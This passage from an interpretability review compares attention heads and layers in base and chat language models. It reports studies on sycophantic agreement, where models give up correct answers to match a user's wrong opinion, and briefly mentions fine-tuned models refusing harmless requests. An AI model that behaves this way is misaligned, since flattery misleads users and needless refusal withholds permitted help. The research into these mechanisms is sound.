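When the prompt made a terse claim, the chat models followed it much less than the base models did, even though chat tuning is meant to make a model do what users ask. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models less likely to accept bare contradictions, but that a well-written false passage can still change their answers.

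But the passages differ from the terse prompts in more than evidence. They repeat the false answer three to five times and end in a question-and-answer format, and either could make the false answer more likely. The terse prompts also repeat their opening words, so a model can produce "basketball" by copying what followed those words the first time. Part of the fall may occur only because chat models copy repeated text less. Repeating the terse claim several times without any evidence would help separate these explanations.

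### The decision rule

Pandere and colleagues then looked for the attention heads that decide between the two answers. Following earlier work, they distinguish context heads, which promote the answer in the prompt, from memory heads, which promote the remembered one. They scored each head by how strongly a small change in its output would affect

$$L = \text{logit}(\text{context answer}) - \text{logit}(\text{memory answer})$$

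and compared the highest-scoring heads of each base model with those of its chat version. They scored the connections between components with EAP-IG.

They set the rule for interpreting the results in advance. Overlap above 0.6 counts as high and below 0.3 as low. If node overlap is high and behaviour has changed a lot, the result counts as gating. This is "strict gating" if edge overlap is also high, and gating with rewired edges if it is low. If both overlaps are low, the result counts as rewiring. If both are high and behaviour has hardly changed, tuning is taken to have had no real effect.

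The table gives the overlap between base and chat models on the terse prompts.

| Components compared | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 context heads | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Top 10 memory heads | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Average of the two, used for the verdict | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Top 20 heads of either kind | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Top 10 edges | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Top 50 edges, used for the verdict | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
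| Top 1,000 edges | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Pandere and colleagues classify Llama as strict gating. They classify Qwen and Gemma as gating too, but leave open how far tuning changed the wiring, because the edge overlaps fall between the two thresholds. The important heads stayed in the upper half of the network, and their median position moved by at most two layers.

To check the heads' roles, the researchers measured how much each head pulls towards the context answer and towards the memory answer, and combined the two into an index:

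$$S = \frac{\text{context pull} - \text{memory pull}}{|\text{context pull}| + |\text{memory pull}|}$$

A pure context head scores 1, and a pure memory head scores −1. Only two or three heads per model pair switched roles after tuning, and the average score changed by less than 0.05.

### Ablating the context heads

The overlaps are correlational, so Pandere and colleagues also mean-ablated the five highest-scoring context heads in each model. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of five heads from the same half of the network. In the table, the share lost is the drop in how often the model follows the terse claim, divided by its original rate.

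| Model | Rate before ablation | Change, context heads | Share lost | Average change, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 0.675 | −0.31 | 46% | 0.00 |
| Llama, chat | 0.263 | −0.10 | 38% | −0.01 |
| Qwen, base | 0.645 | −0.41 | 64% | −0.03 |
| Qwen, chat | 0.220 | −0.12 | 55% | +0.02 |
| Gemma, base | 0.870 | −0.83 | 95% | 0.00 |
| Gemma, chat | 0.369 | −0.34 | 92% | 0.00 |

In all six models, ablating the context heads had a larger effect than ablating any of the ten random sets. The absolute effect was much smaller in the chat models, but they lost a similar share of their context-following. So when a chat model follows the false claim, it depends on a few context heads about as much as its base model did. This is the study's best evidence that the base model's mechanism still works in the chat model. The evidence for the memory heads is weaker. Ablating them raised context-following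 by 0.04 to 0.25, but in Llama some random sets had a larger effect.

The researchers put more weight on another result. They amplified, mean-ablated and zero-ablated the context heads, then did the same with the memory heads. All six interventions moved context-following in the predicted direction in all six models, and the researchers put the probability of 36 matches by chance at 1 in $2^{36}$. That calculation treats the results as 36 independent coin flips. But replacing a head's output with its average is almost the same intervention as zeroing it, amplifying it is the reverse, and a base model shares most of its important heads with its chat version. The researchers had also chosen the heads because their gradients predicted these effects. The comparison with random heads is therefore far more informative than the number of matches.

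Backup components make it harder to compare ablation effects between models. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) found that the same backup components respond to ablation in both the base and chat versions of four models. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, however, they respond more strongly in the chat version, where one neuron reached 3.00, compared with 1.65 in the base model. A head can seem less important in a chat model because other components compensate more for its removal.

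### Whether the verdict of gating holds

Qwen only just meets the threshold for gating. Its base and chat models share eight of their top ten context heads and seven of their top ten memory heads, which gives overlaps of 8/12 and 7/13 and an average of 0.603. One fewer shared head in either list would have lowered the average to about 0.54 or 0.55, which is inconclusive under the rule. Using the top 20 heads instead of the top ten gives 0.54.

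The edge results depend on the cut-off. With the top 10 edges, all three model pairs count as high. With the top 1,000, none does, though all score at least 0.3. Pandere and colleagues fixed the cut-off at 50 beforehand, so they couldn't pick one to suit the results, but that doesn't show 50 is the right choice. The models have between 87,000 and 390,000 edges, so the top 50 make up less than 0.1% of them.

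The rule also distinguishes gating from rewiring by node overlap alone. If tuning kept every important head but changed all the connections between them, the rule would still classify the change as a kind of gating, even though the computation might be entirely different.

High node overlap rules out wholesale replacement of the important heads. Some of the apparent differences between base and chat models may be noise, like the differences between Frank's resampled lists of refusal heads. That possibility strengthens the case that the important heads are the same in both models, particularly in Llama and Gemma.

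Finding the same important heads in the base and chat models doesn't show why behaviour changed. Suppose the context heads add 3 to the logit for "basketball" and the rest of the model adds 2 to the logit for "soccer", so the base model answers "basketball". Tuning could change the MLP blocks so that the rest of the model adds 4 to "soccer" instead. The chat model would then answer "soccer", even though every context head attends to the same words and produces the same output as before. The important heads could be the same in both models without tuning having gated any of them.

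Pandere and colleagues say that tuning changes only the heads' gain, but neither their overlap scores nor the role index can detect a change in gain. A head with a context pull of 3 and a memory pull of 1 scores 0.5 on the role index, and still scores 0.5 if tuning halves both pulls. The smaller ablation effects in the chat models are consistent with a lower gain, but we would also expect them in any model that follows the prompt less often before ablation.

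Node overlap doesn't track the change in behaviour. In Gemma, tuning lowered context-following by 0.501 on the terse prompts but by only 0.005 on the passages. Yet the top-10 overlap, with context and memory heads ranked together, was higher on the terse prompts (0.82) than on the passages (0.67).

The researchers gave both versions of each model the same plain text, without a chat template (the markers and layout that a chat model normally receives). This keeps the comparison fair, but like the plain-text test of Vicuna, it would miss a gate that responds to the chat markers. They also didn't compare the models' weights or move activations from one model into the other, though they list cross-model patching as future work. Patching could show whether the chat model's context heads had changed or whether something else was outweighing them.

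Pandere and colleagues expect that methods developed on a base model for steering or pruning heads will also work on its chat version. The overlap makes this prediction reasonable, but they didn't test it. Even if the same heads matter in both models, an intervention strong enough to change the base model's answer could have too little or too much effect in the chat model.

### Heads that carry a user's opinion

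Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly each head contributes to it, so a change in gain can be seen. The study used multiple-choice science questions that a model answers correctly until the user names a wrong option.

They patched each head with its output on the same question without the opinion. If $\Delta$ is the right answer's logit minus the suggested answer's, the head's effect is

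$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

For example, suppose the right answer leads by 4 without the opinion and trails by 2 with it, a shift of 6. If patching a head reduces the deficit from 2 to 1.4, the patch undoes a tenth of the shift, so the head's effect is 0.6/6, or 0.1.

To separate the effect of the opinion from that of the answer, the researchers also swapped the letters of two options without stating any opinion. In the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, heads from layer 17 upwards mattered in both tests, so they seem to retrieve whichever answer the model is going to give. A smaller set of earlier heads mattered only when the prompt included an opinion. The researchers patched the four strongest of these on questions selected because the model's answer had followed the opinion, and the share of sycophantic answers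 fell from 100% to 13.5%.

They then repeated the measurements on the base model.

| Measure | Early heads (carry the opinion) | Late heads (retrieve the answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 heads shared by base and chat | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of effects across heads | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope of chat effects against base effects | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest heads, base | 0.051 | 0.117 |
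| Average effect of the ten strongest heads, chat | 0.116 | 0.118 |

The late heads are almost unchanged. The early heads exist in both models, but the ten that are strongest in the chat model have more than twice as much effect there as in the base model. Chen and colleagues conclude that tuning amplifies the heads that carry the opinion and leaves answer retrieval unchanged. If they are right, this is a clear case of gating in which tuning increases the strength of existing heads. Simply counting the heads that the two models share would not reveal it.

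The doubling is probably an overestimate, because the researchers picked the ten early heads for their strength in the chat model. That favours heads whose measured effects were high there by chance. The slope of 1.33, which covers all the early heads, suggests a smaller increase. Choosing the heads on half of the questions and measuring them on the other half would remove this bias.

The prompts also differed in format, since the chat model received its chat template and the base model received plain text. Chen and colleagues gave both models the same wording, a bare statement such as "The answer is (B)", because a base model has no settled convention about who "I" refers to. But the template alone could make the early heads more active, without any change in their weights. Running the chat model on plain text as well would help separate the effect of the template from that of tuning.

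Each effect is also a share of the total shift, and the comparison includes only questions that both models get wrong once the prompt includes the opinion. The comparison therefore shows that these heads account for a larger share of the shift in the chat model, but not that tuning made the model more sycophantic.

The overlap between lists of the top ten early heads depends on the kind of pressure in the prompt. Within the same chat model, the list for multiple-choice questions shared eight heads with the list for open-ended questions, and eight with the list for prompts where the user described the wrong answer without naming it. The base and chat models shared seven, only slightly fewer. But when the user just asked "Are you sure?", only four of the ten heads were the same, and some of the new heads seemed to suppress the model's original answer. The comparison with the base model covers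 only stated opinions, so tuning might have changed these new heads in a different way.

### Moving weights and attention patterns between models

*Many Biases, One Circuit* reports a cross-model test, which the studies of knowledge conflict and sycophancy lack. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue towards a wrong option, such as a user's guess, a fake earlier answer or an irrelevant fact. In the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, they replaced the outputs of eight heads with the outputs those heads gave without the cue. This restored the right answer in 69% to 92% of the cases where the cue had changed it, while doing the same to random sets of eight heads restored it in at most 8%.

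They then copied the base model's query and output weights for the most important heads into the chat model. This made almost no difference to how often the chat model gives in, though it should have if tuning had changed these weights so that the heads follow cues. Moving weights can affect this behaviour, since copying the early layers of an instruction-tuned model into its base made the base model give in more often.

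The result means that the query and output weights of these heads don't account for the difference in behaviour, which must come from somewhere else, such as the layers that supply the heads' input. In all but one model, it could also come from the key and value weights, which the researchers didn't copy. The heads may still behave differently in the base and chat models, because a copied head receives its input from the rest of the chat model.

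The same study shows that prompt format can greatly distort comparisons. Four of the six base models could barely answer questions in chat format, so they had few right answers to abandon. As a result, tuning appeared to make four models more likely to follow cues. In plain text, which both versions can process, three of those four increases disappeared or reversed. Across all six models, tuning significantly lowered the rate of following cues in four and raised it in one. This agrees with Pandere and colleagues, whose chat models also resisted terse false claims better in plain text. But in their usual chat format, the tuned models still followed cues in 4% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the cue, so resistance in plain text doesn't reliably predict how they behave in use.

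Very little training is enough to activate the heads in chat format. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no cues. In chat format, it then followed cues at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting eight heads in this fine-tuned model, the same eight they had already found in Meta's chat version, undid 54% to 73% of the changed answers. Training on 200 examples is unlikely to build a new circuit that uses the same eight heads, so this is good evidence that tuning activated a mechanism that pretraining had already built.

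The researchers also traced a later change to attention. In OLMo-2-7B and Tulu-3-8B, a chat model built on Llama-3.1-8B, the final reinforcement learning stage made cues more effective than they had been after DPO. The researchers swapped attention patterns between the post-DPO and final versions of each model in six middle layers, just below the heads that attend most to the letter of the suggested option. When the cue was a user suggesting an answer, the swap moved each version's behaviour 61% to 73% of the way to the other's. In OLMo, swapping only the queries moved behaviour more than half of the way.

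In the first control experiment, some random sets of layers unexpectedly had just as large an effect in Tulu. The researchers noticed afterwards that these sets all included layer 17, which contains another important head. They then tested 20 new random sets for each model, excluding layer 17, the middle layers and the layers of the heads above them, and none moved the behaviour by more than 30%. So the change can act through at least two places in Tulu, but not through just any layers.

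When the researchers adjusted attention only in the heads that attend to the suggested letter, Tulu's behaviour didn't move towards the other version's at all. A study that looked for changes only in the heads it ranked most important could therefore find the right circuit and still miss what had changed. However, the researchers ran the swap between two late stages of training, not between a base model and its chat version.

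### Using an anchoring circuit in the other version of a model

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to shift towards an irrelevant number. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* compares base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 100 numerical questions, each with nine possible answers. An unrelated sentence about a slot machine introduces a low or high number, and a control prompt replaces the number with a row of X's.

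The researchers defined each model's circuit as its top 5% of edges. Base and chat versions share 64% to 66% of these edges (see the comparison of task circuits). This overlap equals a Jaccard score of 0.47 to 0.49, which falls between Pandere and colleagues' thresholds for rewired and preserved wiring.

The researchers also tested whether a circuit found in one version works in the other. They ran a model on the control prompt, replaced all activations outside the circuit with those from the prompt with the number, and measured how much of the difference between the two prompts the circuit recovered. A score of 1 means it recovered all of the difference. Random sets of edges of the same size scored about 0.

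| Model tested | Low number, own circuit | Low number, circuit from other version | High number, own circuit | High number, circuit from other version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.917 | 0.291 | 0.998 | 1.103 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat | 0.890 | 1.863 | 1.066 | 0.875 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.678 | 0.405 | 0.856 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 0.408 | 0.166 | 0.864 | 0.571 |

The other version's circuit mostly works well for high numbers but not for low ones. For low numbers, it recovers less than a third of the difference in Qwen's base model and overshoots by 86% in Qwen's chat model. The share of common edges is almost the same in all these comparisons, but the fraction recovered ranges from 0.17 to 1.86, so overlap did not predict whether a circuit would work in the other model.

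Not all of these failures are due to tuning. In Llama's chat model, the circuit found for low numbers recovers only 0.408 of the low-number effect, while the circuit found for high numbers recovers 0.807 of it. The ranking of heads behind the low-number circuit is clearly unstable, so a poor result with the base model's circuit may come partly from noise.

Larger circuits transfer much better. Averaged over all circuit sizes, circuits taken from the other version of the model score between 0.90 and 0.99, about the same as the model's own circuits, while random edges score between 0.25 and 0.33. But circuits that contain more than a fifth of all edges account for 80% of this average. Tuning seems to preserve the broad set of connections involved in anchoring but change which small subset is enough to reproduce it.

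This is the closest available test of the prediction that tools carry over from base to chat models, and the result is mixed. Someone who wants to reduce anchoring by editing a few edges would have to check them again in the chat model. But Pandere and colleagues made their prediction mainly about heads, which may transfer more reliably than edges.

### Heads that attend to an empty thinking block

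Reinforcement learning can also work through heads that already control a model's behaviour. Qwen3 models can write out their reasoning before answering or skip it, and the chat template makes them skip it by inserting an empty thinking block. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained three of these models on mathematics with thinking turned off. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition problems rose from 0.17 to 0.43, but its answers also became longer and more like those it gave in thinking mode. In the original model, they stopped the 5% of heads that attend most to the empty block from attending to it. This moved the model's internal state 78% of the way to thinking mode, compared with 3% for random heads. They then copied head outputs one at a time from the trained model into the original. A single head, which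 places a quarter of its attention on the empty block, reproduced 44% of the shift caused by training.

Much of the change therefore occurs in these heads, but the experiment measures a shift in activations on fixed texts, so it doesn't show how much of the gain in accuracy depends on them. In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues restored the original model's activations along just eight directions that distinguish the two modes, which removed 75% of the gain in accuracy. Most of the improvement seems to come from reasoning that the model could already do in its other mode. Zhu and colleagues started with a finished reasoning model, so their result doesn't show how a base model first acquires that ability.

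### Cases in which the important heads change

New heads should be easiest to find where training teaches something the base model rarely did, such as refusing requests or writing out long chains of reasoning. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compared circuits before and after training for reasoning. In models trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, about two thirds of the original heads stayed in the circuit, but many others joined it. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B this way themselves, about half of the new heads appeared within the first 100 steps, and most remained at the end. Reinforcement learning added far fewer heads, which joined and left the circuit during training.

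The ablation results are inconsistent. Park and colleagues switched off five to ten of the new heads in two of the models trained on a stronger model's reasoning. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the score on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30, and the score on the 2025 competition fell from 26.6% to 16.6%. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the 2024 score rose from 40.0% to 53.3%, so that model evidently didn't need these heads for those problems.

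In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, by contrast, switching off about ten of the new heads lowered the scores sharply, often to almost zero. The trained model therefore depends on these heads, but they may not be specific to reasoning. In the smaller of the other two models, switching off heads from a circuit for trivia questions lowered every score to zero, so some heads are evidently necessary for almost anything the model does.

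How Park and colleagues built the circuits may also exaggerate the difference. In both the original model and the reasoning model, they looked for heads that favour that model's typical way of starting an answer over the other model's. The circuits before and after training are therefore for slightly different tasks, and some heads could have entered the later circuit for that reason alone.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) gives a milder example in ordinary chat models. It examines heads in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B that carry a word-like representation of the task in the prompt. The base models already have such heads, mostly the same ones as the chat models, and their causal effect is similar, but the chat models have more of them for most tasks.

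The base and chat models have the same number of heads in the same places, so a head that appears on a list of important heads only after tuning already existed in the base model. It may have done the same job there, but too weakly to pass the cut-off, in which case tuning only amplified it. Or it may have had another function, in which case tuning rewired it. The list can't distinguish these cases, but comparing what the head attends to and writes in both models on the same prompts would help.

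## Exchanging layers between base and chat models

Comparing heads one at a time can miss changes that only have an effect in combination. Researchers can test for such changes by building mixed models, with the early layers of a base model below the late layers of its chat version, or the reverse. The two halves fit together without an adapter because tuning leaves heads and neurons in their original positions.

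### Activations on web text and on instructions

In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) compared the activations of the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-9B. For each text in a collection, they took the vector that a layer produces at the last token and found its neighbours, the ten other texts with the most similar vectors. Two layers count as similar if they give each text mostly the same neighbours. In a collection of 2,048 texts, unrelated layers would share about 0.5% of their neighbours by chance.

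The base and chat models had similar activations at every depth on web text, but their later layers were much less similar on prompts that test instruction following. This is consistent with gating, whose effect would depend on the input.

It would also fit other kinds of change, because the two models have different tasks at the end of an instruction. In a news article, both predict the next word. After an instruction, the chat model predicts the start of an answer, while the base model may predict more of the instruction. Late layers hold much of that prediction, so their activations should differ wherever the models' outputs do.

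The comparison also can't show where the difference begins. Wolfram and Schein suggest that the later layers may perform the functions that tuning targets, or that the developers may have trained only those layers. Tuning may also have changed the early layers, in a way that affects activations only in later layers.

### The four-cell test

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, developed a test that separates these possibilities. Both models start from the same plain prompt and add their most probable token at each step until they disagree. At that point, the chat model prefers one token, $t^+$, and the base model another, $t^-$. Zhou then runs four models on the text so far, with early layers from either model and late layers from either model, and measures the chat token's lead in each:

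$$Y(\text{early}, \text{late}) = \text{logit}(t^+) - \text{logit}(t^-)$$

With $B$ for base layers and $C$ for chat layers, the effect of replacing the base model's late layers with the chat model's is

$$\Delta_{\text{base}} = Y(B, C) - Y(B, B), \qquad \Delta_{\text{chat}} = Y(C, C) - Y(C, B)$$

$\Delta_{\text{base}}$ is the effect with the base model's early layers, and $\Delta_{\text{chat}}$ is the effect with the chat model's. The interaction is their difference, $I = \Delta_{\text{chat}} - \Delta_{\text{base}}$. All four models use the chat model's output layer, so the output layer can't cause the difference. The late layers compute their own keys and values from the vectors they receive, instead of reusing stored ones from another model.

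Zhou ran the test on five pairs of base and chat models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. The late layers began about 60% of the way up the network. On average, the chat model's late layers raised the chat token's lead by 0.759 logits when the early layers came from the base model, and by 2.439 logits when they came from the chat model. The difference between these, 1.680 logits, is the interaction. It was positive in all five pairs, ranging from 1.253 in Llama-3.1-8B to 2.534 in Mistral-7B.

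The late changes thus have only 31% of their usual effect when the early layers come from the base model. The source of the early layers also affects which token ranks first. Installing the chat model's late layers made the chat token the top choice in 22.3% of cases when the early layers came from the base model, and in 51.3% when they came from the chat model.

A nonzero interaction requires changes in both halves of the network. If tuning had changed only the late layers, the two early halves would be identical, so $\Delta_{\text{base}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{chat}}$ would be equal. If it had changed only the early layers, the two late halves would be identical, and both effects would be zero. An interaction of zero is harder to interpret because it can also occur when both halves changed but their effects add up.

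The interaction is also symmetrical. Rearranging the formula gives

$$I = \big[Y(C,C) - Y(B,C)\big] - \big[Y(C,B) - Y(B,B)\big]$$

so the early changes gain exactly as much from the late ones as the late changes gain from the early ones. The number shows that the two sets of changes work together, but not which of them matters more.

### Seven models from the same base

The size of the interaction depends heavily on the training. Zhou used the same 1,400 prompts and the same boundary at layer 19 of 32 to compare seven models that different developers had made from Llama-3.1-8B.

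| Model | Main training | Interaction (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | mathematics | −0.54 |
| Tulu, after instruction tuning | instructions | +0.46 |
| R1-Distill | reasoning text from a stronger model | +1.39 |
| Meta's chat version | instructions and preferences | +1.57 |
| Hermes-3 | general assistant training | +1.65 |
| Tulu, after DPO | preferences | +1.73 |
| Tulu, final version | reinforcement learning | +2.20 |

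The three Tulu models come from successive stages of one training process. The interaction grew at each stage, and most of the increase came with DPO. But Zhou measured each model at a different set of points, those where it differed from the base model, so the differences between stages don't measure exactly how much each stage added.

OpenMath2 shows that a large change in late layers doesn't have to depend on changes in earlier ones. On mathematics prompts, its late layers raised the lead of its preferred token by 3.430 logits when they followed the base model's early layers and by 3.275 when they followed OpenMath2's own. The base model's early layers evidently supply almost everything these late layers need, which fits the idea that mathematics training builds on abilities the base model already had.

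Further training doesn't automatically create an interaction either. Zhou continued training the same base model on code or on biomedical text, and the loss on new text of the same kind fell by nearly 5% in both cases. On the 1,400 common prompts, the interaction was −0.002 for the code model and +0.018 for the biomedical model. On biomedical prompts, the biomedical model's interaction was +0.283, so an interaction can be confined to the subject of the training.

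### Familiar instructions and new codes

The seven models differ in too many ways to show what causes the interaction. Zhou therefore trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B to give the same answers to two kinds of request. Each short problem had an answer in plain text, in the data formats JSON and XML, and spelled backwards. One set of models learned to produce these formats from ordinary instructions, and the other from made-up codes such as "::DAX::", which meant nothing to the base model. The problems, answers, number of updates and training settings were the same for both sets, and all the models produced the requested format at least 99.8% of the time on new problems.

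| Base model | Training run | Interaction, familiar instructions | Interaction, new codes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | +0.83 | +3.88 | +3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2 | +0.37 | +9.87 | +9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | +1.58 | +5.71 | +4.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | −4.55 | −2.45 | +2.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | −6.22 | −2.50 | +3.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | −3.82 | +2.91 | +6.73 |

The codes increased the interaction by an average of 5.56 logits in Qwen and 4.18 in Llama. Two models can therefore give the same answers while dividing the computation differently between their early and late layers. Zhou suggests that the base model already associates a familiar instruction with the right format, whereas the early layers must first learn to interpret a new code. The late layers could in principle have learned to interpret the code instead.

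Most of the Llama values are negative, even with new codes. A negative interaction means that the late changes help less when the early ones are present, for example because either set alone could produce much of the effect. The experiment therefore shows that new codes shift the interaction upwards, but not that learning something new always makes late layers depend on early ones. The size of the shift in Qwen is also uncertain, because it fell from 5.56 to 2.15 when Zhou measured only the logit of the correct token, without comparing it to another token's. The shift in Llama hardly changed under this measure.

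### What the interaction means for gating

In Zhou's results for the five chat models, more than two thirds of the late layers' effect disappears when the lower layers come from the base model. Much of what tuning changed in the late layers therefore works only with changes in the lower layers. This contradicts the simplest version of gating, in which tuning adds a switch near the top of an otherwise unchanged network to select among answers that the lower layers have already prepared.

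Gating can still be spread over several layers. Suppose the base model's early layers write a signal of strength 1 when the prompt contains a request, and tuning raises it to 3. Tuning also makes a late neuron respond to the signal, adding 0.8 logits to the chat token per unit of signal. The late change then adds 0.8 logits when the early layers come from the base model and 2.4 when they come from the chat model, an interaction of 1.6, which is close to Zhou's average. The four-cell test would give the same result whether tuning only changed the strength of a signal and neuron that already existed, which is gating, or built a new connection between them, which is rewiring.

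The test treats 40% of the network as one block, so it can't identify the heads or neurons responsible. Finding them would require patching individual components, as Prakash and colleagues did for entity tracking. Their results are compatible with Zhou's because a circuit can keep its heads while its inputs change. In the sycophancy circuit that Chen and colleagues studied, for example, only the earlier heads became stronger.

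*Alignment is Localized* (2025) describes an experiment that moved activations from a DPO-tuned Llama-3.2-1B into its base model, one layer at a time. Activations from the middle layers made the base model favour the preferred answers more, while those from early and late layers had little effect. As with the value fetchers in entity tracking, these activations already include the results of changes in earlier layers, so the experiment can't show which weights caused the effect. It also used only one pair of models.

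Mixed models are also artificial, because their late layers receive vectors they never received in training. Zhou checked in several ways whether this mismatch explains the interaction. Rotating one model's vectors to match the other's as closely as possible left the average interaction almost unchanged, at 1.615 compared with 1.609. Moving the boundary anywhere from 40% of the way up the network to the final layer left the interaction positive in every pair, though it shrank from 1.67 to 0.34. These checks make a simple mismatch an unlikely explanation, but a mixed model could still behave in ways that neither original does.

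The test also covers only points where the two models disagree. The interaction is largest at the first disagreement and 56% as large at randomly chosen later ones. Still, these single tokens can affect the final answer. On school mathematics problems, Zhou forced Meta's chat model to use either its own token or the base model's at a disagreement, then let it finish. It got 74.9% of the problems right with its own token and 71.7% with the base model's.

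### Mixed models outside the range of both originals

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives an example of how mixing layers can create new behaviour. The study asked models whether a person or an AI had written a German text and scored their answers with $d'$, which is 0 when the answers don't separate the two kinds of text, positive when they separate them correctly, and negative when they rank them the wrong way round.

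The base version of the open model Apertus 1.5 8B scored 0.43 on textbook summaries, and instruction tuning lowered this to −0.04. Replacing only the base model's first layer with the tuned version raised the score to 0.73, while replacing the first eight layers lowered it to −0.50. Of 18 mixtures of this model's base and tuned layers, 6 scored reliably outside the range between the two original models.

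Mixing layers doesn't disrupt every task. When Laubrock tested the same mixed models on true and false factual statements, a task that tuning had hardly affected, the mixed models scored close to the original ones. But the original models did well on that task, while their judgements of authorship were close to guessing and so easier to disturb. The size of an effect in a mixed model is therefore weak evidence of how much of the original behaviour those layers cause, especially when that behaviour is weak.

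### Exchanging the processed prompt

*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) used one model to read the prompt and another to write the answer, instead of dividing the network by depth. While a model writes, its attention heads reuse the keys and values they computed for earlier tokens. Loos and Eberle had the original model write an answer using the keys and values stored by a fine-tuned model, then did the reverse.

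The tests covered 12 behaviours in each of three models. Habits such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests mostly transferred with the stored vectors. The original model's weights could therefore produce these habits once the fine-tuned model had processed the prompt, which is strong evidence for gating. But skills such as extracting data records mostly depended on using the fine-tuned weights to write the answer.

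Much of the effect came from a few tokens, particularly those in the chat template and the system prompt (a standard instruction placed before the user's message). Because these tokens were the same in every training example, fine-tuning could easily tie a general behavior to them.

The results don't transfer directly to training a base model into a chat model, because all three starting models were already chat models and the main experiments trained only small adapters on narrow tasks. When Loos and Eberle used higher learning rates or trained all the weights, the fine-tuned models depended less on the stored vectors for their new behaviors. The original models could already answer in German, so the test doesn't show whether tuning can leave a more difficult skill intact but unused.

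### Information that a model holds but does not use

A model can fail at a difficult task even when the relevant information is present in its network. Laubrock found this with statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In the base versions of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus, a linear probe separated true statements from false ones perfectly, but the models' answers scored only 0.80 and −0.88, where the highest possible score is 4.54. Instruction tuning raised these scores to 3.36 and 4.54.

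The probe doesn't show that the base models represented truth in a form their answers could use. In both base models, a probe trained on statements without "not" ranked false negated statements above true ones, apparently because it detected only whether the city and country belong together. After tuning, the same kind of probe ranked them correctly. Tuning therefore changed how the models represented the statements, at least near the answer, as well as how they used that information.

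The two models improved in different ways. In OLMo 2, Laubrock copied the tuned model's vectors for the statement into layer 12 of the base model, which transferred 82% of the improvement. The base model's upper layers could therefore already use the information if they received it in the right form. In Apertus, the same exchange transferred at most 23% at any layer, and most of the improvement came from how the model processed the tokens after the statement. The base versions of Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B already judged the negated statements perfectly.

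Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) report in *Encoded but Not Decoded* that tuning can also make information harder to recover. They tested whether models can identify who is meant to leave in "John promised Mary to leave" (John) and "John told Mary to leave" (Mary). Their 48 sentences were in English, Chinese and German. They measured how often a model chose the right person, averaged over two question formats, and how often the best linear probe could identify that person from the model's activations. Guessing gives 0.5 on both.

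| Model | Probe, base | Probe, chat | Behaviour, base | Behaviour, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.938 | 0.833 | 0.594 | 0.510 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.986 | 0.958 | 0.708 | 0.771 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.812 | 0.625 | 0.573 | 0.510 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.958 | 0.750 | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.604 | 0.667 | 0.562 | 0.469 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning can change how a model uses information without changing what it encodes, but in their results both seem to have changed. In Qwen3-0.6B, probe accuracy fell by 10.5 percentage points and behaviour by 8.4, so behaviour fell more only relative to its starting value. Probe accuracy fell in four of the five pairs, and in Llama-3.2-3B it fell by 20.8 points while behaviour stayed the same. In Gemma, probe accuracy rose after tuning while behaviour got worse.

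With only 48 sentences, the evidence for any one pair is weak. The fall in Qwen3-0.6B's probe accuracy amounts to five sentences, or fewer than four when averaged over three training runs of the probe. The probes may also have relied partly on particular verbs. When Lu and colleagues tested them on verbs missing from their training data, accuracy on sentences like the one with "promised" dropped sharply in all the smaller models they checked. Tuning could therefore have weakened information about individual verbs rather than general knowledge of the grammar. A lower probe score also doesn't establish deletion, because the model might hold the information in a form that a linear probe can't read.

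The drop in behavioural accuracy is just as hard to interpret. When Lu and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B directly who would leave, tuning lowered accuracy on sentences like the one with "promised" from 0.708 to 0.250, but raised it on sentences like the one with "told" from 0.375 to 0.583. Overall, the base model chose the first person named about two thirds of the time, and the chat model about one third. Tuning seems mainly to have reversed which person the model chooses more often, since neither version distinguished well between the two types of verb in this format.

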